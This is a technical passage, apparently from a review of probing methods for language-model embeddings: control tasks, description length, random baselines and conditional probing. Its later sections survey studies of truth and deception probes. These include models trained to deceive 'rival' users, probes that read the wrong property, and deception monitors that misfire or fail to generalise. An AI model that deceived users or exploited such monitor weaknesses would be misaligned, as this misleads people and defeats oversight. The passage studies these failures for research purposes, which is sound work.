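| Dependency label, English | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all eleven, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that BERT doesn't seem to encode much more about syntax than a simple baseline.

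The 12% figure understates BERT's contribution. English dependency labels have 4.48 bits of entropy. fastText reduces that to 1.00 bit, and BERT removes more than half of the remainder.

The two baselines also show a problem with the interpretation, because the measured gain depends heavily on how easily a probe can extract information, which mutual information does not measure. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so in theory they hold the same information about its part of speech. Yet fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty in English, compared with 0.64 for the other baseline. In Tamil, which had only 6,329 training words, the figures were 0.47 and 1.57. FastText gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe can learn more from few labels.

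With perfect probes, the gain would be the same for every encoder that gives each sentence unique vectors. It would measure how much a sentence adds to what a word alone reveals about its part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that this is a property of language rather than of BERT.

### Ease of extraction as the goal

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the goal, and measure usable information instead. They treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the encoder stores the property. A linear probe and an MLP probe test different hypotheses, so the one with the higher score isn't necessarily the better choice.

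*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) measures how much an embedding helps a learner that has seen a given number of labelled examples. This quantity can be negative. With very little data, the learner overfitted and made worse predictions from BERT's vectors than it would have by ignoring the input. Under certain conditions, the measure approaches the usable information for the learner's family of probes as the amount of data grows without limit.

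Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction in Pimentel's own terms. They rearranged the formula for a probe's cross-entropy:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q),$$

where the last term is the divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. A low cross-entropy can come from an informative representation or from a probe that has learned the task well. The distinction is therefore valid, but a single score can't separate the two causes.

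Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If selectivity is measured in cross-entropy, both methods estimate information with an error of the form

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} + \text{constant}.$$

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) show that the errors of Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and Pimentel and colleagues' information gain differ only by irrelevant terms if the controls are perfectly random. This requires the control labels to be independent of the embedding, and the real labels to be independent of the control function's output. Neither condition holds for the controls these two papers use, so the proof does not cover them. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend on the word, which can usually be identified from the embedding. Pimentel and colleagues' control function preserves the word's identity, which is a strong clue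 to its part of speech.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments don't settle the matter either. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain, using part-of-speech tags in three languages. The correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement because measuring the same criterion in accuracy and in cross-entropy gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. But all these correlations are low, so the choice of criterion seems to matter a lot.

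### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from embeddings by imagining that Alice sends the labels to Bob. Both have the embeddings of $N$ texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If there are $K$ possible labels and no way to predict them, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits.

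If Alice and Bob both had the same trained probe $q$, Alice could use short codes for the labels to which $q$ assigns high probability. A label $t$ for an embedding $h$ would then take $-\log_2 q(t \mid h)$ bits. But Bob can't train the probe without the labels he is waiting for, so a fair count must include the bits needed to get the probe to him.

The online code does this without sending the probe's weights:

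1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, training procedure and random seed. They divide the data into blocks that end at items $N_1 < N_2 < \dots < N_S = N$.
2. Alice sends the first block's labels without any prediction.
3. Both train a probe on those labels. Their probes are identical, so Alice can use hers to encode the second block.
4. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has every label.

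The total length is

$$L = N_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=N_i+1}^{N_{i+1}} \log_2 q_i(t_j \mid h_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the probe trained on the first $N_i$ labels. In practice nobody sends anything. The experimenter trains the probe on growing shares of the data (Voita and Titov start at 0.1% and roughly double each time) and adds up its penalties on each next block.

Suppose there are 64 phrases, each favourable or unfavourable, and two encoders, A and B. For simplicity, assume each probe assigns the same probability to the correct label throughout a block.

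| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Probability of correct label, A | Bits, A | Probability of correct label, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | nothing | 0.50 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.80 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 17–32 | 16 labels | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 11.8 |
| 33–64 | 32 labels | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 10.3 |
| Total | | | 15.4 | | 38.1 |

Sending the labels without prediction would take 64 bits. If both probes reach a probability of 0.95 after training on all 64 labels, their final scores are the same, but B's code is more than twice as long because its probe needed more examples.

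If Bob had started with the final probe, sending the labels would have taken 4.7 bits with either encoder. Voita and Titov attribute the remaining bits, 10.6 for A and 33.4 for B, to the probe itself. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that the online code uses every bit to encode labels and none to encode weights. But it also proves that this kind of excess is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights, which supports Voita and Titov's reading.

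Their second method, the variational code, counts the weights directly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log_2 q_\theta(t_j \mid h_j)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over the weights $\theta$ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits to encode. Training minimises the total number of bits, so it removes hidden units that take more bits to encode than they save elsewhere in the sum.

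### A control task that beats the real one

Voita and Titov applied both codes to part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, using a large MLP probe and Hewitt and Liang's control task. Layer 0 holds ELMo's word vectors, which don't depend on context. Description lengths are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Length, real | Length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
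| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, so selectivity is −2.6. This happens because a word completely determines its random tag, whereas the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But the random tags take 302,000 bits to encode, compared with 173,000 for the real tags, because real tags follow patterns that a probe can learn from fewer examples. The variational code gives a similar result. Training reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

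Voita and Titov call accuracy "wrong" here and description length correct. More precisely, accuracy correctly shows that word vectors determine the random tags more fully than the real ones, while description length shows that the real tags are easier to learn.

Description length was also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task for eight of ten probe designs, but the real task had the shorter code for all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the probe's random seed, while their description lengths stayed well apart. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopted description length partly because ordinary probing results depend heavily on such settings.

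The choice of probe still matters. In the balanced "not bad" example, a linear probe can't shorten the code for polarity, but an MLP probe can once it has seen enough examples to learn the product.

The amount of data can also change which encoder looks better. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) points out that description length depends on the size of the dataset. In the example above, suppose that with more data B's probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.99 while A's stays at 0.95. After about 380 more labels, B's total code is shorter than A's. The paper proposes fixing a target loss instead and measuring how many examples or extra bits it takes to reach it.

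### Where control tasks mislead or don't apply

*Probing via Prompting* put trainable vectors in front of the text and had a frozen GPT-2 predict the label as the next token, without a separate classifier. It compared this method with ordinary probes on a part-of-speech task and a control task, and repeated the part-of-speech task on a GPT-2 with random weights.

| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random weights |
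|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods by selectivity, because it learns the random tags most easily, but the best by the random-weight test, where it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%). The random-weight result suggests that prompting learns little on its own. The control task assumes that only the probe can learn random tags, but prompting had only 7.66% accuracy on that task when the model's weights were random, so much of its ability to learn the tags came from the trained model.

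The random-weight result is ambiguous too. The added vectors work through GPT-2's own layers, and *Probing via Prompting* itself raises the possibility that random layers are too noisy to steer. A low score on random weights would then show that training failed, not that the method is unable to learn a task by itself.

In some experiments, a control task has nothing to measure because no word appears in both the training and the test set. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) left out the control task for this reason in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. They trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. The probes were right more than 80% of the time for most layers, while the language models themselves answered such questions with close to the 33% accuracy of guessing.

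Memorising whole words can't explain the result, but a probe could still do fairly well on new words by copying the count from related ones. "Distribute" and "distribution", for example, share most of their letters and probably have similar vectors. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so the probe might be relying on word length. Keeping related forms together in either the training or the test set, and adding a baseline that uses only word length, would test both explanations.

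### Encoders with random weights

Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder shows how much of the probe's score depends on the encoder's training. The untrained score can be high. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) trained part-of-speech classifiers on a tenth of the available labels. They reached 90.5% on an untrained network's first layer, against 95.5% on the best layer of a trained language model. On more detailed grammatical categories, the scores were 77.0% and 89.4%. *No Training Required* (2019) found that untrained ways of combining trained word vectors gave surprisingly good sentence representations.

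Random layers help because they mix neighbouring words into each token's vector without destroying the word's identity. Voita and Titov measured this by keeping ELMo's trained word vectors and randomising all the layers above them. Each table cell gives accuracy, then online code length in thousands of bits. The trained and randomised networks are both read at the first layer.

| Task | Word vectors only | Random layer | Trained layer |
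|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3%, 462 | 95.7%, 294 | 97.8%, 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9%, 1,149 | 77.6%, 1,081 | 86.4%, 570 |
| Dependency label | 80.9%, 175 | 90.3%, 106 | 94.0%, 74 |

For part of speech and dependency labels, the random layer provides most of the improvement over word vectors. For phrase types it provides little, so training matters much more. Voita and Titov argue that description length shows the effect of training better than accuracy does. But the error rates, such as 4.3% and 2.2% for part of speech, separate the random and trained layers about as clearly as the code lengths do.

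Comparing a trained network with a random-weight one can overturn a conclusion that passes other controls. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports that linear probes could read many chemical properties from a network that designs molecules. Shuffling the labels reduces such probes to chance, but a network of the same design with random weights did essentially as well on every property, and came within 0.005 of the trained network's score for drug-likeness. The information came from the description of the atoms and the network's structure, not from training.

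Training a language model usually improves probe performance. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) averaged results over 247 tasks about word forms and found that randomly initialised models did significantly worse than trained ones. The size of the gap depends on the probe. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) compared trained and random encoders of recorded movement. On one benchmark, training added 4.3 points with a linear classifier but 2.7 with a classifier that also used timing.

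An untrained encoder isn't always the lower limit either, because training can make a property harder to read. In the 2018 study, one encoder trained to predict neighbouring sentences scored 34.3% on part of speech in its second layer, compared with 85.0% for the untrained network.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what an embedding contributes. Suppose an embedding records the part of speech only for ambiguous words. A probe on it will do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, because most words aren't ambiguous. The difference is negative, even though the embedding contains the information that the word vectors lack.

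Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes. One probe receives the baseline together with the embedding $R$, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the embedding. With cross-entropy as the score, the difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R).$$

In the polarity example, where nine in ten phrases contain no "not", a baseline of word valence gives a linear probe 0.53 usable bits. Suppose the embedding is a single number that is 0 for "good" and "bad", +1 for "not bad" and −1 for "not good". Alone, it determines polarity only for the negated phrases, so it provides 0.10 bits, and subtracting the baseline gives −0.43. But valence plus twice the embedding equals the polarity of all four phrases. A linear probe given both can therefore remove the whole bit of uncertainty, so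 conditional probing measures the embedding's contribution as 0.47 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing on the ELMo puzzle from the previous section, where the first layer seemed to hold more information about part of speech than the second. Subtracting the word-vector baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the gap came from information that the word vectors already offered. In RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, part-of-speech information appeared to fade in the deeper layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part available from the word vectors faded. For sentiment, the two methods gave almost the same results in both models.

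### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How well will this classifier work on similar new text? | Held-out accuracy |
| Could the probe have succeeded by memorising recurring words or other units? | Selectivity |
| How much does context reveal about a property beyond the word itself? | Gain, with the strongest probes available |
| How easily can a probe learn the property from these embeddings? | Description length, for a stated probe and amount of data |
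| Did the encoder's training make the property easier to read? | The same probe on an encoder with random weights |
| What does the embedding add to something simpler? | Conditional probing |

Conditional probing with averaged word vectors as the baseline would be a good first test for the polarity of real phrases. A positive result on new adjectives would mean that polarity is easier to read from the embedding than from the words alone. Repeating the test with a randomly initialised encoder would show whether the result depends on training or whether almost any way of mixing the vectors for "not" and "bad" would produce it.

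## Can a probe score well while reading the wrong property?

Yes, because a probe is trained only to predict the labels. If another property gives the same labels, the probe may read that property instead and still score perfectly on new examples of the same kind. A control task with random labels doesn't detect this mistake. Probes for truth and deception have repeatedly read the wrong property, and the best remedy so far is training data in which the competing properties give different labels. Even a probe that reads the right property doesn't show that the model uses it. Testing that requires intervening in the model, but the usual intervention, removing the probe's direction, often leaves the property in place.

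### When two properties share their labels

A confound usually differs from the labels on a few examples, such as the negated phrases in the earlier sections, and scoring the probe separately on those examples reveals it. In the extreme case, called label aliasing, two properties have the same labels on every training example, so there are no exceptions to score.

Suppose an experimenter trains a polarity probe only on phrases without "not". The negation sign $n$ is then always +1, so polarity, $v \times n$, equals word valence, $v$. A probe that reads valence will correctly classify every phrase without "not", including those with new adjectives, but misclassify every negated phrase.

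The labels can't determine which property the probe learns, so the choice depends on the embedding and the training method. Say that one coordinate of the embedding holds valence as $c_1 v$ and another holds polarity as $c_2 v n$. On plain phrases the two differ only in scale. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives each coordinate a weight proportional to its scale, so for some positive $k$ the probe's score is

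$$k\,(c_1^2\, v + c_2^2\, v n).$$

For negated phrases, $v = -vn$, so the score becomes $k\,(c_2^2 - c_1^2)\,v n$. The probe gets every negated phrase right if the polarity coordinate is larger and every one wrong if the valence coordinate is larger. In both cases, it classifies every plain phrase correctly.

Hewitt and Liang's control task can't separate these cases, because its random labels are unrelated to both valence and polarity. A probe that can read only valence and a probe that can read only polarity would each have a selectivity of about 50 points. A surface classifier can't distinguish the two properties either, since their labels are identical.

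### Truth probes and the word "not"

This problem appeared early in work on truth probes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell that uses a language model's internal vectors to predict whether a statement is true. The training statements covered topics such as cities, animals and companies, and few contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann held out the scientific facts when training MLP probes on LLaMA 30B, then tested the probes on those facts and on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

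| Test | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training on more data | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes did worse than guessing. For the last row, the training data also included the plain versions of the facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but the probes still scored close to chance.

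A probe could read whether a sentence is true, or whether it would be true with any "not" removed. These two properties agree for sentences without "not" and are opposites for negated sentences, so a probe that read only the first would score 100% on negated facts, and one that read only the second would score 0%. The actual scores fit a mixture of the two, or some other property that correlates with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including "true and commonly believed" and "true and in the style of Wikipedia". They doubt that better data could rule out all of these, because experimenters can only use statements they can label with confidence.

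Training without truth labels didn't avoid the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on pairs made of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$. The probe gives each a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2 .$$

The first term trains the probe to give two probabilities that add up to one, and the second trains it to be confident. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it satisfies both terms perfectly, regardless of which sentences are true. On the last layer, the trained probes came close to this solution. Their average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across runs. Rescaling the plain and negated vectors separately should have hidden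 the negation, but it didn't prevent this result.

Later truth probes usually train on both plain and negated statements, so that the labels separate truth from negation. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes one design, Truth2D, that learns one direction for truth and another for negation, then classifies statements using only those two directions. This deals with negation, but other properties can still match the truth labels.

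### The ally and the rival

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls complete agreement between two labels "perfect aliasing" and builds a game to study this problem in isolation. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter comes next.

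| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to write, if L means 0 and K means 1 | K | L |

An experimenter might train a truth probe on ally trials, where the model is supposed to be honest. On those trials, the prescribed answer is always the true one. A probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would therefore have the same inputs and labels, so training would produce the same probe.

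On rival trials the two labels are always opposites, which fixes how the probe's two AUROCs are related. Let $x_1$ be a random rival trial with secret bit 1, $x_0$ one with secret bit 0, and $f$ the probe's score. Counting ties as half,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} &= P\big(f(x_1) > f(x_0)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(f(x_1) = f(x_0)\big),\\
\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} &= P\big(f(x_0) > f(x_1)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(f(x_1) = f(x_0)\big).
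\end{aligned}
$$

On rival trials, the AUROCs for truth and for the prescribed answer add up to one, because in any pair of scores either one is higher or the two are equal. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth on these trials therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train some models to play the game. In the original version, these models gained 1.5 points for deceiving a rival and lost 2 for telling a rival the truth. Other models only had instructions to deceive. The table gives the truth AUROC on rival trials, using vectors from the final layer.

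| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

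The last column shows that the secret bit was still linearly readable from the same vectors, though an observer who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Reversing the ally-trained probe wouldn't have fully solved the problem, because the reversed probe would misread the ally trials. Truth in this game depends on the prescribed answer and the user's role in the same way that polarity depends on $v$ and $n$, so a linear probe couldn't have computed truth from the answer and role alone.

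The Mistral model gave rivals the same bit regardless of the truth, so about half of those answers were false. Its labels were aliased as completely as Gemma's, but its ally-trained probe still read the truth well. Aliasing can therefore produce a reversed probe but doesn't always do so, as in the example with $c_1$ and $c_2$. In several of the models with reversed probes, ally-trained probes read the truth perfectly from earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

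The comparison was unequal because the probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, twice as many as the ally-trained probes, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. Extra ally trials wouldn't have resolved the ambiguity, since their labels would have matched too. But the experiment doesn't show how many rival trials are needed, and someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may have none.

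The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may also have read a copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In one Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models reliably deceived rivals in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the main result.

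### Refitting can look like a change in the model

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model they compare. If the training labels fit more than one property, each probe may learn a different one, and the scores will then vary even if the truth is equally readable for every prompt and model.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. Across 14 wordings, the new probes' truth AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under one further wording and then left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14, so the low scores are not evidence that some wordings made the model hide the truth. For one wording, both the new probe and the unchanged one classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so an ordinary validation set would have given no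 reason to prefer either. On the rival trials, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one scored 0.986.

Keeping one probe isn't always better than refitting. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the game with a stated bit to the version with an inferred bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while new probes reached 1.000. Reporting both scores at least shows whether a difference depends on refitting.

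### What sets off a deception probe

Deception probes often learn to distinguish a model's representations of the same factual sentence after two different prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The labels record which prompt preceded the sentence, so any other difference between the prompts is confounded with deception.

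A "deception probe's" score may depend mostly on the wording of the two sentences in its prompt pair. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompt pairs, factual sentences, layers and choices of tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they wrote 57 prompt pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma.

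On one test of lies told under pressure, probes trained with the standard prompts had an AUROC of 0.374, and probes trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure had 0.697. Across ten tests, the standard prompts averaged 0.689. Choosing the best prompts for each test raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, so that figure is optimistic. Probes trained on examples from the tests themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a linear probe could separate the classes, but the probes trained on the contrast between two instructions had mostly learned something else.

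Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes for false alarms on text in which the model wasn't trying to fool anyone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and the other on role-played scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. In the recital test, for instance, the model played an actor rehearsing a student's line about a grandmother's surgery.

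| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% for both probes |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |

The rates depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. A higher threshold would lower them, but the probes would then miss more lies. Even so, rates near 100% on a harmless rehearsal are hard to reconcile with a probe that detects an intention to deceive. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, false statements or topics related to deception. The alien test fits the false-statement explanation, at least judging by the paper's example, in which the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results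 may not apply to other probes or models.

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user sees the same misinformation whether or not the model is playing a role. They had models answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe trained on the same kind of role-played scenes separated these answers from ordinary correct ones with an AUROC of 0.941. Gupta and colleagues' definition would count many of these detections as errors.

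That 0.941 was itself partly due to a confound. The false answers all followed a persona prompt and the correct ones all followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore put both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. They also built three tests in which truth disagrees with another property:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
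- Persona belief: the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers on Llama-3.3-70B. It covers five of the nine earlier probe versions the researchers tested, as well as their new probe.

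| Training data | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain and negated, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-played reasons to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
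| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all five earlier probes ranked wrong answers in the right format above correct answers in the wrong format. In ordinary training data, an honest answer usually also does what the prompt asks, so the labels for honesty and compliance are nearly the same.

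The new probe's training data broke that link. It combined plain and negated statements with questions where the prompt required the wrong answer. Von Klinski and colleagues labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The perfect scores on the three tests are therefore unsurprising. The score of 0.976 with a shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such personas. Some confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt, so the low score must have come from something other than those three properties.

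A probe's scores can also reverse on new kinds of lie. In one test by Moustafa and colleagues, a model under pressure from a harmful request denied knowing things it did know. Logistic regression and Truth2D, trained on other lies, had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.15. A probe on the model's vector after a follow-up question about deception scored no higher than 0.42. But a new probe on that same vector, trained on half of the test set, scored about 0.95 on the other half. The classes were again separable, but the probe had learned the wrong direction from the earlier training data.

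More powerful detectors learn shortcuts from the same data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to recognise their own lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Detectors generalised best between superficially similar situations, such as two in which the model claimed to lack an ability. Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels, about a quarter of which changed when a second model reviewed them.

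Even a perfect falsehood detector would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models can reliably mislead without saying anything false.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone whose uncle gives reliably wrong stock tips. That person can make good forecasts by reversing the tips. But it would be odd to call those forecasts the uncle's beliefs, because he invests according to the original tips. Likewise, a probe's output can be accurate even if the model never acts on it.

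The Othello experiments tested for use by adding directions to the model's vectors and checking which moves it then predicted. Another common test removes a direction instead. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the experimenter replaces each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

while the model runs, and measures how much worse it does its task. People often take a large drop as a sign that the model needs the property and no drop as a sign that it doesn't.

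Both conclusions assume that removing the probe's direction removes the property, and *Refit the Probe* shows that it usually doesn't. The paper trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, removed the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what was left. On the bracket task, the original and new probes for a transformer both had an accuracy of 1.000. On parity (whether a string has contained an even or odd number of ones so far), the original probe for another network had an accuracy of 0.987 and the new one 0.988.

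The simplest explanation is that the vectors encode the property more than once. The paper gives the example $h = (y, y)$ with a probe that reads only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. Performance collapses if the model was using the first coordinate and doesn't change if it was using the second, but the property is still present in both cases. The example requires a probe that ignores the second copy, because a probe that weighted both coordinates equally would point along $(1, 1)$, and removing that direction would erase $y$ completely.

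A property can survive the removal of a probe's direction even without a second copy, because that direction often differs from the feature's own. In the earlier example with "cat" at $(1, 0)$ and "happy" at $(0.6, 0.8)$, the probe for "cat" points along $(0.8, -0.6)$ to avoid interference from "happy". Removing that direction turns the vector for "cat" into $(0.36, 0.48)$, which is shorter and lies along the "happy" direction. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, a new linear probe can still detect "cat" with 75% accuracy.

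*Refit the Probe* recommends a more thorough method, iterative nullspace projection. The experimenter removes the probe's direction from the representations, trains a new probe on what remains, removes that direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. The experimenter then removes all these directions from the model's representations as it runs, to test whether the model needs them. Removing many directions can damage the model whichever ones they are, so the paper compares the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

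The new test reversed the old conclusion. On parity and a task about combining permutations, removing one direction had eliminated less than 5% of the networks' accuracy above chance. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of it in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions eliminated at most 4%. In one run, a small network kept its full accuracy after 23 directions were removed and a new probe performed at chance. This is good evidence that this network didn't need parity to be linearly readable at that layer.

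This test has weaknesses too. In many runs, new probes still scored above chance after the maximum of 100 out of 128 directions had been removed. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions was also very harmful, so only comparisons with fewer directions are informative. The random sets matched the number of directions removed but not necessarily the amount of variance in them. And a model may use a nonlinear form of the property that no linear probe can find.

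Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, broke the computation in Gemma-2-2B into many small features and traced which ones contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the model's next token. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that contributed only to the next token changed it every time but left the probe's score at 101.8. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token in 25% of cases. The next token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since a model that has recognised a toxic quotation might act on it several sentences later.

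In Jayabahu's game, the direction from the better truth probe had less influence on behaviour. On rival trials where the secret bit was 1, adding different amounts of the ally-trained probe's direction to one Gemma model moved its share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%. The direction from the better probe, which was trained on both kinds of trial, moved it only between 37% and 52%. The added direction was the same on every trial, so it may simply have pushed the model towards answering "1". The experiment therefore doesn't show which property the model uses.

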